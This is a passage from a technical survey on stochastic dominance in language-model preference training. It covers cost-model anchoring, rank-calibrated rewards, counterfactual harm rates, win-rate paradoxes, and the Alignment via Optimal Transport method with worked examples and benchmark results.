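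*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that this anchor is too weak. A prompt with k responses has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so ten responses give 10 labels and 45 comparisons. The paper's examples include two responses labelled safe that the *Safe RLHF* cost model scored as unsafe. In principle, a cost model can fit both kinds of data, since costs of −3 and −1 mark both responses as safe and still rank them. But if the comparisons outweigh the labels in training, the boundary between safe and unsafe responses can shift away from zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains its cost model as a classifier instead.

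Even with a perfect anchor, the cost doesn't measure how much damage a response does. A cost of 5 means that annotators would almost always call the response unsafe, but it could still do less damage than a response with a cost of 2. An openly abusive insult, for example, could have a higher cost than subtly wrong advice about a drug dose. Pooled dominance in these costs therefore compares policies by how clearly unsafe their responses are.

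Absolute judgements are hard to avoid when a method must respect a fixed limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to be safe, and collects absolute harmlessness judgements as well as comparisons. Comparisons alone could show that one policy is safer than another, but not whether either is safe enough.

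*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models people's valuations of a response as normally distributed, and identifies their mean and standard deviation from the probabilities of exceeding two known thresholds. For example, suppose "acceptable" means a valuation above 0 and "excellent" means one above 1. If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it excellent, the mean and standard deviation of its valuations are both 1.

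Numerical ratings can anchor a reward model too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models on groups of four rated responses per prompt. One version learned both each prompt's average rating and the differences within the group, and another learned only the differences. At the larger of two model sizes, the first version's top 30% of responses had an average rating 0.118 points higher than the second's. Yet the second version ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% versus 75.3%). A designer who tests reward models only on comparisons within prompts could therefore choose the wrong one for a pooled requirement.

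Some repairs only set the constants by convention. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the lowest, which is meaningless if each model has its own constants. Its training objective therefore includes a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. This gives the models a common zero, but it pulls the average score of a pair towards zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible.

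### Ranking responses against the reference's own

A designer can also get rid of the constants without any new judgements. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace each reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. The calibrated reward of a response y is the probability that a random reference response z scores lower, with a tie counting as half:

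C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)).

A rank of 0.9 means the response beats about 90% of what the reference would have produced. Any change to a prompt's rewards that keeps their order, such as adding a constant, leaves the ranks the same. If there are no ties, the reference's ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every prompt. Pooled dominance then simplifies to F(u) ≤ u for every u, where F is the distribution function of the learned policy's ranks.

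In the two-prompt example, the reference always ties with itself, so it has a rank of ½ on both prompts. The new policy has a rank of 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so it fails, with or without the extra 10 points.

Even with ranks, pooled dominance does not imply dominance on each prompt. Suppose a new policy's responses rank evenly across the top half of the reference's responses on one prompt and across the bottom half on another. If the two prompts are equally common, the pooled ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, just as the reference's are. The new policy therefore passes the pooled test despite being clearly worse on the second prompt.

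Ranks also don't reflect how much a prompt matters or how much better one response is than another. A drop from 0.9 to 0.1 counts the same for a limerick as for a question about a drug dose, and every response that beats all of the reference policy's responses scores 1, however good it is.

The ranks must be estimated from a sample of reference responses. Balashankar and colleagues use K = 100 per prompt and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated rank at a given prompt is within √(log(2/δ)/(2K)) of the true one. At 95% confidence the bound is 13.6 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes more than 18,000 responses per prompt.

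The low end, where safety failures would be, is the hardest to measure. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the standard error of an estimated rank as √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true rank and n is the number of reference responses. With the 30 responses per prompt that Matrenok and colleagues use, the estimated rank of a response whose true rank is 1% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, almost twice the true rank.

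How ties are counted matters when rewards take only a few values, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Matrenok and colleagues count a tie as a full win. If every sampled reference program fails every test, a new program gets a rank of 1 whether it fails or passes them all. Under the half-win rule, the failing program gets ½ and the passing one gets 1, so the improvement raises the rank.

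### When the mix of prompts changes

A pooled guarantee holds for one mix of prompts. In the two-prompt example with the original scores, if the second prompt has share p, the new policy scores 0.1 or less with probability p, and the reference does so with probability 1 − p. Dominance therefore fails when p exceeds 50%. The original mix had p at exactly 50%, so a shift to 51% breaks the guarantee. Above 55%, the new policy also has a lower mean than the reference, and at 80% its mean is 0.3, compared with 0.8 for the reference.

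Conditional dominance guarantees dominance under any mix of the tested prompts, because the proof works for any weights. Conversely, a policy that dominates under every mix must dominate at each prompt, since a mix can consist entirely of one prompt. The guarantee does not cover prompts that were not tested.

A designer who expects only moderate change in the mix of prompts can require pooled dominance for a range of mixes. The gap F(t) − G(t) is linear in the shares, so checking the extreme mixes is enough. If the second prompt's share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the designer needs to check only those two values. In this example, the policy fails at 60%.

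Score thresholds don't carry over well between datasets either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a threshold for each reward model that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer data. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses in the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 differ in both their prompts and the sources of their responses, so the prompts may not explain the whole change.

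The new policy can also change the mix of prompts. If a better assistant attracts harder questions, its scores after launch may be worse than the old assistant's even if it is better on every question. Engineers can separate the effect of the new policy's answers from the effect of the changed mix by running both policies on the same prompts.

### How finely to compare

Testing dominance at every prompt takes far more data than testing it on responses pooled across prompts. Balashankar and colleagues' bound applies to any distribution function, so it can be used to estimate roughly how much more. Estimating one policy's pooled distribution function to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 responses. Doing this for each of 1,000 prompts at once takes about 2.1 million. Each prompt needs about 2,120 responses, rather than 738, because the designer has to divide the 5% chance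 of error among the prompts.

Engineers can draw many responses to the same prompt from a language model, but records of people rarely contain two identical cases. Bugni, Canay and Kim (2025), in *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points*, address this by choosing a few values of interest and using only the observations nearest to each. In one application they test whether small school classes dominate regular ones in student achievement when the teacher has the median level of experience. The test measures the largest violation of dominance between the distribution functions of the two nearby samples, and rejects dominance if that violation is too large to be due to chance. It assumes that outcomes change smoothly enough for nearby observations to be informative. This is a natural assumption for years of experience but a doubtful one for prompts, since changing one word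 can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

Yang, Zhuang and Song (2026), in *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance via Copula Derivatives*, test a range of values of the conditioning variable at once, which requires a model of how the outcome depends on that variable. They compared the adult incomes of people who had the same childhood income but whose parents had different levels of education. The comparison between high and low education met their criterion for dominance, but the comparisons of each with the middle group were inconclusive. Their method leaves out the extremes of the outcome distribution, where the estimates may be unstable, so it would miss the rare disasters that motivate many dominance requirements. Both tests assume dominance unless the data provide enough evidence against it, so a policy can pass simply because the sample is small.

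Even with unlimited data, conditional dominance can be too strict. Suppose a new policy has an independent 0.1% chance of being slightly worse than the reference on each of 10,000 prompts, and is better on the rest. The chance that it is worse on none of them is about 1 in 22,000. One remedy is to use the new policy only on prompts where it dominates and the reference everywhere else, much as Petrik and colleagues combine policies state by state. The combined policy meets the requirement if the designer can reliably identify the prompts where the new policy dominates.

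An intermediate choice is to require dominance within groups of prompts or users. A medical chatbot's designer might separate questions about symptoms, medication and appointments, pool the scores within each group, and require F(t|g) ≤ G(t|g) for every group g. The guarantee still holds if medication questions rise from 10% to 40% of the traffic. It can fail if the medication questions themselves change, say from vitamins to opioids. Even when it holds, individual users in a group can get lower-scoring responses than they would under the reference policy. Adding the same constant to all of a group's scores doesn't affect whether dominance holds, but adding constants that vary within the group can.

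| Where dominance must hold | Survives a change in the mix? | Depends on prompt constants? | Responses needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled over 1,000 prompts | No | Yes | 738 |
| Within each of 10 groups | Only if the mix inside each group stays the same | Only on differences inside a group | About 12,000 |
| At each of 1,000 prompts | Yes | No | About 2.1 million |

The designer should fix the groups before seeing the results, since the grouping can determine whether a policy passes. In the two-prompt example, the new policy passes if both prompts are in one group and fails if they are in separate groups. The groups don't have to be equally broad. A designer could test a few dozen high-stakes prompts, such as questions about overdoses, individually and pool the routine ones.

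## Better distributions and the people who end up worse off

A dominating policy can leave some people worse off, as Carla and Dev were in the earlier example, and the two outcome distributions don't show how many. Suppose four users score 1, 2, 3 and 4 under the reference policy and 2.1, 3.1, 4.1 and 1.1, respectively, under a new policy. The new policy's sorted scores are 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1. Every quantile is 0.1 higher, so the new policy dominates. Three users gain 1.1 points each, but the fourth loses 2.9.

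The same two distributions fit very different stories about the four users:

| | Everyone keeps their rank | The top user drops to the bottom | The bottom user jumps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who scored 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| User who scored 2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| User who scored 3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| User who scored 4 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Share of users who lose | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
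| Largest loss | None | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The harm rate is the share of cases that turn out worse under the learned policy than they would have under the reference policy. Dominance holds in all three columns, so it cannot distinguish a policy that harms nobody from one that harms most users.

### What the data can show about harm

Calculating the harm rate requires knowing both outcomes for each case, but a patient in a trial gets only one of the two treatments. The trial shows how outcomes are distributed under each treatment, but not how each patient's two outcomes are paired, and recruiting more patients doesn't help. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that for yes-or-no outcomes an experiment determines the harm rate only if, in each group of similar people, at least one of the two options gives everyone the same result. For example, if the old assistant never solves a certain kind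 of problem, the new one cannot do worse on it.

Otherwise the two distributions give only a range. Let X and Y be the outcomes of the same case under the learned policy and the reference policy, with F and G as their distribution functions. Without further information about the cases, Kallus's bounds are

max [F(t) − G(t)] ≤ P(X < Y) ≤ 1 − max [P(Y ≤ t) − P(X < t)],

where each maximum is over all thresholds t. The lower bound counts the cases that must have crossed a threshold. If 30% of the new outcomes are at or below 5, compared with 20% of the old ones, at least 10% of cases must have fallen from above 5. The upper bound counts the cases that cannot have lost. In the four-user example, the user who scored 1 cannot do worse, because the new policy's lowest score is 1.1, and the harm rate can be anywhere from 0 to 3/4.

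The lower bound is zero exactly when the learned policy first-order dominates the reference policy. As the earlier coupling result implies, dominance means only that the data are consistent with nobody being worse off.

Information about the users can narrow the range of possible harm rates. Suppose two assistants each solve half of all problems. The harm rate of switching from one to the other could be anything from 0 to 50%. But if half the users are novices and half are experts, and the old assistant solves 90% of the novices' problems and 10% of the experts', while the new one solves 10% of the novices' and 90% of the experts', then between 80% and 90% of the novices lose from the switch, and at most 10% of the experts do. The overall harm rate is therefore between 40% and 50%.

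Kallus applied the bounds to an experiment in France in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. The estimated average effect of moving people from private to public counselling was slightly positive. For a yes-or-no outcome, a higher success rate is the same as first-order dominance, so without information about the jobseekers the lower bound on harm was zero. Accounting for their characteristics raised the lower bound above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, which indicates that some people would have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling.

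For yes-or-no outcomes, such data can prove harm only in groups whose success rate falls. A designer can avoid this harm by keeping the reference policy for those groups. But people in other groups may still be harmed. If a group's success rate rises from 50% to 60%, up to 40% of its members could be people who would have succeeded under the reference policy but fail under the new one.

A CVaR requirement doesn't solve this problem, because CVaR averages the lowest scores rather than the largest losses. When the top user drops to the bottom in the worked example, the lowest quarter of scores rises from 1 to 1.1, while the worst-affected quarter of users loses 2.9.

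### Training a policy to avoid harm

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise harm during training. They compare each action a with a reference action a′, which the designer can fix in advance or take from a reference policy. In state x, the harm rate is

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x),

where Y(a) is the outcome an individual would have under action a. They also define a harm value, the average size of the loss, in which anyone who doesn't lose counts as zero. The two measures can disagree. In the table of four users, the harm rate is higher when the bottom user jumps to the top (3/4 versus 1/4), but the harm value is higher when the top user drops to the bottom (0.725 versus 0.675).

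Their motivating example has four patients, who receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Operating on everyone at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, with an average harm rate of 1/2 relative to medication. Operating only at the first step gives a total of 29 and an average harm rate of 1/4. The second round of surgery adds one point to the total, but two of the four patients do worse than they would have on medication.

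The training objective is the outcome minus β times the harm rate. At the second step, surgery averages 3 points per patient and medication averages 2.75, so any β above 0.5 makes medication the better choice. The method estimates the harm rate for each recorded decision and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome. It then trains on the adjusted records with fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action by repeated regression.

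The records don't contain the pairs of outcomes that the harm rate requires, so Li and colleagues assume a copula, a formula that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. Theirs is a Gaussian copula, in which a single correlation ρ controls how closely a person's two outcomes move together. With normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate becomes

Φ((r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / √(σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′)),

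where r is the mean outcome, σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations under the two actions, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The data cannot reveal ρ, and Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

The harm rate depends heavily on the choice of ρ. Suppose an action raises the mean outcome by 1 and the standard deviation is 2 under both actions, so the action first-order dominates the reference action. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ = 0, 31% if ρ = 0.5 and zero if ρ = 1. Even at ρ = −1 it is only 40%, whereas Kallus's upper bound for the same two distributions is 80%. Under this formula, an action with a higher mean can never harm more than half of the people who receive it. Varying ρ therefore doesn't cover all the possible harm rates, because the shape of the copula is also an assumption.

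In simulations with a linear model, a small penalty (β = 0.1) reduced the average loss relative to the reference action from 0.126 to 0.070, while the average discounted outcome fell only from 2.304 to 2.264. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 left the average loss at 0.043 but reduced the outcome from 1.712 to 0.981. This was below the 1.249 achieved by the policy that generated the data, which the learned policy was meant to improve on. In a nonlinear simulation, the average loss at β = 0.9 was 0.035 instead of 0.096, and the outcome was 3.380 instead of 3.780. Li and colleagues set ρ = 1 in both simulations, which is correct when the same random noise affects both possible outcomes, as it did in the simulated data. Real data don't reveal the correct value of ρ.

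They also used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations. A policy trained without the penalty had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 26.8%.

| Assumed correlation | Outcome, β = 3 | Harm rate, β = 3 | Outcome, β = 7 | Harm rate, β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.324 | 12.2% | 5.095 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.317 | 12.6% | 4.901 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 5.701 | 13.0% | 5.066 | 7.7% |

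Choosing treatments at their recorded frequencies did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 38.3%. Li and colleagues report the same 26.8% harm rate for the unpenalised policy at all three values of the correlation ρ, although their formula makes a fixed policy's harm rate depend on ρ. At most one of the three comparisons therefore likely uses the same ρ for both policies. The harm rates are also estimates from the copula model, and no record of these patients could confirm them.

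### Winning more often

People who compare language models often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's response is better than the other's. If X and Y are independent draws from the two policies and a tie counts as half, the win rate is P(X > Y) + ½P(X = Y).

Dominance guarantees a win rate of at least one half when the draws are independent. The reference policy has a win rate of exactly one half against itself, and replacing one of its draws with a draw from a dominating policy cannot lower the chance of beating any given score. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) points out that this guarantee can fail when the draws are dependent. For example, if we compare every new score of the four users with every old one, the new policy wins 10 of the 16 comparisons, or 62.5%. But if the bottom user has jumped to the top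 and we compare each user's new score with their own old score, the new policy wins only one of the four comparisons.

Medical statisticians call this kind of disagreement Hand's paradox. According to *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), ruling it out requires strong assumptions, such as that the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome. *Who's Winning?* (2026) explains that trials still report the comparison between different people because, unlike the comparison within one person, it can be estimated from the data. But *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) argues that a patient choosing a treatment wants to know the comparison within one person, and shows that the two comparisons can favor different treatments.

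A win rate above one half doesn't imply dominance. Suppose the reference policy always earns 1, and a new policy earns 2 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise. The new policy wins 60% of comparisons, yet its mean is −38.8. The win rate can also stay above one half when the spread is much larger. If two policies have independent, normally distributed returns, the one with the higher mean always wins more than half the time (*Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance*, 2018). A policy with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 100 therefore wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with one that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

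The win rate is attractive because it ranks any two policies, whereas dominance leaves many pairs unranked. However, *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) explains that the win-rate ranking is not transitive. Suppose policy A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible comparisons. A designer who adopts any policy that wins more than half the time could replace A with C, C with B, and B with A again. Exact dominance in a fixed score rules out such cycles.

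Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue for win rates in *Preference learning made easy*. They prove that any evaluation based only on preference data must be a form of win rate if it rises with the probability that annotators prefer a response and weights prompts and responses by how often they occur. Their definition of a win rate allows any increasing function of the preference probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one such function gives the average reward, which would reflect the size of the 100-point losses in the example above. The ordinary win rate barely distinguishes a loss of 100 points from a loss of 10, because annotators almost always reject the worse response in both cases.

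Their result is compatible with a dominance requirement. Suppose we compare two policies on one prompt by their win rates against a single fixed response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each increasing function of the preference probability then corresponds to an increasing utility function of the reward. One policy first-order dominates the other when it does at least as well on the win rates defined by all of these functions. Reporting the ordinary win rate means choosing one of these utility functions. CVaR fails the second condition because it gives extra weight to the worst responses, which is the reason to use it.

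Engineers can learn more about individual cases with language models than doctors can with patients, because they can run both policies on the same prompt and see both scores, though they still don't know what the user would have done with each response. How the scores pair up depends on the random numbers each model uses to choose its words. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving both models the same random numbers. Suppose a prompt has one good response and one bad one, and the reference policy gives the good response 50% of the time and the new policy 60%. With independent random numbers, the new policy's response is worse in 20% of pairs. With shared numbers and a suitable sampling method, it is never worse. Both figures are correct, so a harm rate for random responses means little unless the engineers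 say how they paired them.

The pairing can change which model ranks first. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models and two prompts in which the first model has the highest average win rate with shared random numbers and the lowest with independent ones. The disagreement would disappear if each tie counted as half a win instead of none, because the win rate would then depend only on the difference between the models' success rates. In an experiment with 500 user questions and GPT-4o as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place under independent sampling. With shared random numbers, the uncompressed model was clearly ahead.

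### Does each person have a claim?

Anyone who accepts dominance as sufficient also accepts what economists call anonymity, the principle that only the distribution of outcomes matters, not who gets which outcome. *On evaluating income distributions* (Saposnik, 1983) shows that for incomes, this kind of dominance is equivalent to a principle of justice associated with the philosophers Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Under that principle, as stated in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, one distribution is better than another if we can match the people in the first one-to-one with the people in the second so that nobody in the first has less than their match. An improvement for every individual always meets this condition, but a distribution can meet it without improving things for everyone.

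The argument for anonymity is that people who didn't know which position they would occupy would all choose the dominating distribution. If each of the four users were equally likely to end up in any of the four positions, the new policy would be a better gamble for all of them. Anonymity also gives no special weight to whichever policy came first. The fourth user can complain of losing 2.9 points under the new policy, but if that policy had been in place from the start, switching to the old one would make three users lose 1.1 points each and lower every quantile.

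In *Non-anonymous growth incidence curves, Income mobility and social welfare dominance*, Bourguignon takes the opposite view, that social welfare should depend on where people started as well as where they end up. The usual way to describe economic growth is to compare income quantiles before and after. Bourguignon instead plots income growth against people's starting positions. For the four users, the first method gives gains of 0.1 at every quantile, and the second gives three gains of 1.1 and a loss of 2.9.

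Carneiro, Hansen and Heckman (2001), in *Removing the Veil of Ignorance in assessing the distributional impacts*, acknowledge the moral arguments for anonymity but doubt that it describes how societies choose policies, since people try to predict how they will fare. They estimated the effects of two American education reforms, one making tuition free at junior colleges and the other putting a four-year college in every county. Neither reform changed the overall distribution of wages much, so a purely anonymous comparison would rate both as about the same as doing nothing. Yet both substantially affected a small group of people, mostly from the middle and upper parts of the wage distribution.

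In medicine, the dispute is over what "first, do no harm" requires. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two definitions. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse under a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a treatment has a lower expected value for patients with the same known characteristics. They note that doctors often choose between treatments with equal average results, and can meet the accepted standard of care in doing so even if some patients would have done better on the other treatment.

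Giving extra weight to counterfactual harm can lead to more deaths. Suppose 30 patients in 100 die without a treatment and 20 die with it. The treatment might kill 5 patients who would have lived and save 15, or it might kill 15 and save 25. A rule that gives a death caused by the treatment twice the weight of a life saved would approve the treatment in the first case but reject it in the second, so ten more patients in 100 would die. An ordinary trial can't show which case is true. The problem disappears if harms and equal benefits have the same weight, because benefits minus harms then equals the reduction in the death rate.

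Supporters of the counterfactual approach can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and that a count of deaths ignores this. Sarvet and Stensrud don't endorse either approach, but they object to basing public policy on quantities that nobody can check, even afterwards. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they answer criticism from Mueller and Pearl by arguing that the two approaches always agree about whether harm has occurred and lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. That leaves the moral question of whether a harm should count for more than an equal benefit.

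Whether anonymity is acceptable for a deployed policy depends largely on whether the same people keep losing. If the four scores come from four conversations with one user, that user gains 0.4 points in total, and anonymity is easy to accept. The same is roughly true if four users take turns losing over many conversations. But if the fourth user loses every time, perhaps because the new policy handles their language badly, the other users' gains don't compensate that user.

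## Training on preference data with Alignment via Optimal Transport

Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) was the first prominent use of stochastic dominance in training language models on human preferences. Melnyk and colleagues built it in 2024 by changing one step of direct preference optimization (DPO). For each prompt, DPO compares the score of the response annotators chose with the score of the one they rejected. AOT sorts the chosen and rejected scores separately, then compares them rank by rank, so a gain on one prompt can make up for a loss on another.

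### The log-ratio reward

DPO starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, which gives response y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

We can therefore compute a reward from any policy. For a given prompt, the response with the highest reward is the one whose probability under the policy is the largest multiple of its probability under the reference policy.

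Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to that prompt. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons by minimising the average of

−log σ(β(u − v)),

where u is the log-ratio log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) of the chosen response y₊, and v is the same quantity for the rejected response y₋. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, u is 0.69 and v is −0.69.

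Melnyk and colleagues interpret this loss as a soft version of a constraint, u ≥ v for every pair in the data. Rearranging the terms gives

log(π(y₊|x)/π(y₋|x)) ≥ log(π_ref(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)).

The left side is the learned policy's margin, which measures how strongly the policy favors the chosen response over the rejected one. The right side is the reference policy's margin on the same pair.

### Paired and unpaired dominance

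AOT replaces the pair-by-pair constraint with first-order dominance. The unpaired version needs only a collection of chosen responses, with prompts X₊ and responses Y₊, and a separate collection of rejected ones, with prompts X₋ and responses Y₋. It requires that

log(π(Y₊|X₊)/π_ref(Y₊|X₊)) first-order dominates log(π(Y₋|X₋)/π_ref(Y₋|X₋)).

This version suits data in which people gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to single responses.

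The paired version needs a chosen and a rejected response to each prompt, as DPO does. It requires that

log(π(Y₊|X)/π(Y₋|X)) first-order dominates log(π_ref(Y₊|X)/π_ref(Y₋|X)).

Here the learned policy's margins must dominate the reference policy's margins. Only this version compares the two policies. The unpaired version compares two groups of responses under the learned policy, and the reference policy appears only in the denominators.

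Melnyk and colleagues argue that training on individual pairs does not imply alignment of the whole distribution. This is true of the DPO loss, which can leave some pairs violating the constraint u ≥ v. But if every pair satisfies the constraint, the pairs form a coupling in which the chosen response's log-ratio is never lower than the rejected response's, so unpaired dominance holds. Paired dominance holds for the same reason. AOT's requirement is therefore weaker than the constraint behind DPO.

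Suppose the reference policy has a margin of 2 on one pair and 0 on another. It is about 7.4 times as likely to give the chosen response as the rejected one on the first pair, and equally likely to give either on the second. After training, the margins are 0.5 on the first pair and 2.5 on the second. The sorted margins have risen from 0 and 2 to 0.5 and 2.5, so the learned policy dominates the reference by 0.5 at both ranks. On the first pair, however, it is now only about 1.6 times as likely to give the chosen response as the rejected one, a drop that DPO's constraint rules out.

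### From quantile gaps to sorting

*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) treats both versions as the problem of making one quantity, U, dominate another, V. In the unpaired version, U and V are the log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses. In the paired version, they are the margins of the learned policy and the reference policy. Dominance means that the gap between their t-quantiles, Q_U(t) − Q_V(t), is not negative for any t.

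The simplest measure of violation is the share of quantiles at which the gap is negative. Gradient descent cannot reduce this share, because a tiny change to the policy usually leaves it the same. The share also ignores how large the violations are. Melnyk and colleagues therefore apply a penalty h to each gap and minimise the total,

∫₀¹ h(Q_U(t) − Q_V(t)) dt.

If h(z) is max(−z, 0), this is the quantile shortfall that Chittepu and colleagues use. Its gradient is the same size for small and large violations, so training tends to fix most quantiles and leave a few in violation. Squaring the shortfall makes the gradient shrink with the violation, so many small violations can remain.

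The squared shortfall also can't get training started from a copy of the reference policy, which is the normal starting point. Every gap is zero for that copy, and the squared shortfall is flat at zero. Melnyk and colleagues mainly use the logistic penalty h(z) = log(1 + exp(−βz)), which DPO applies to each pair. It slopes downwards at zero and above, so training can begin, and it continues to widen the gaps after dominance holds.

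The integral is awkward to differentiate because it contains quantiles. A theorem about optimal transport provides a way around this. For any convex h,

∫₀¹ h(Q_U(t) − Q_V(t)) dt = the minimum of E[h(U − V)] over all couplings of U and V.

Optimal transport matches one distribution with another so that the total penalty is as small as possible, where matching u with v incurs a penalty of h(u − v). When the outcomes are single numbers and h is convex, matching equal quantiles achieves this minimum. To see why, take u₁ ≤ u₂ and v₁ ≤ v₂. Matching them in order gives the gaps u₁ − v₁ and u₂ − v₂, while crossing them gives u₁ − v₂ and u₂ − v₁. Both pairs of gaps have the same sum, but the crossed gaps are at least as far apart, so convexity makes their total penalty at least as high. Uncrossing two matches therefore never raises the total penalty, and repeated uncrossing ends with both lists in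 order.

For a batch of n values on each side, the loss is

(1/n) Σ h(u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎),

where u₍ᵢ₎ and v₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values. At each step, the algorithm computes the log-ratios or margins, sorts the two lists, averages the penalties and updates the policy as if the order were fixed. It then sorts again for the next batch.

AOT has no target distribution, and with the logistic penalty, its transport cost falls as U moves further above V. The name can mislead because engineers usually use optimal transport to bring two distributions closer together. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, incorrectly describes AOT as transporting between predicted and target distributions.

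### A batch by hand

Suppose an unpaired batch contains three chosen responses with log-ratios 3, −1.5 and −1, and three rejected responses with log-ratios −0.5, 1 and −2. All six answer different prompts, and β is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Rank | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Penalty | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Middle | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
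| Highest | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The loss is the average penalty, 0.53. Dominance fails at the middle rank, so the update is strongest there. It raises the log-ratio of the middle-ranked chosen response and lowers that of the middle-ranked rejected response, although the two may answer unrelated questions. The update at each rank is weighted by σ(−βz), where z is the gap at that rank. This weight is close to 1 for a large violation and close to 0 when the chosen log-ratio is much higher than the rejected one.

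In the earlier example, where the margins went from 2 and 0 to 0.5 and 2.5, training lowers the paired AOT loss but raises the DPO loss. With β = 1, both losses start at 0.69. The AOT loss falls to 0.47 because the margin at each rank rises by 0.5. DPO compares each pair's margin with its own starting value, and the changes of −1.5 and +2.5 raise its loss to 0.89. At the next step, DPO would weight the first pair about eleven times as heavily as the second, and so undo most of the drop in the first pair's margin. AOT would weight both pairs equally.

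On the same pairs, the AOT loss is never higher than the DPO loss, because AOT takes the minimum over a set of couplings that includes DPO's pairing. The paired AOT loss equals the DPO loss when the learned policy's margins are in the same order as the reference policy's. The two methods therefore take the same first step from a copy of the reference policy, and they start to differ only when training reorders the margins. With one pair per batch, paired AOT is identical to DPO because there is nothing to sort.

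### The 2024 experiments

Melnyk and colleagues compared AOT with DPO and two related methods, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes IPO and KTO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss around a target margin, to reduce overfitting when annotators always prefer the same response. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response, and it treats good and bad responses asymmetrically, much as people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

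Their main training set was UltraFeedback, which has more than 60,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's responses to 805 questions with GPT-4's. The table gives the percentage of wins with Llama-3-70B as the judge.

| Starting model | Before training | KTO | DPO | IPO | AOT, paired | AOT, unpaired |
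|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite-7B | 28.8 | 35.7 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 5.6 | 12.6 | 17.9 | 15.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 14.3 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.4 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 34.3 |

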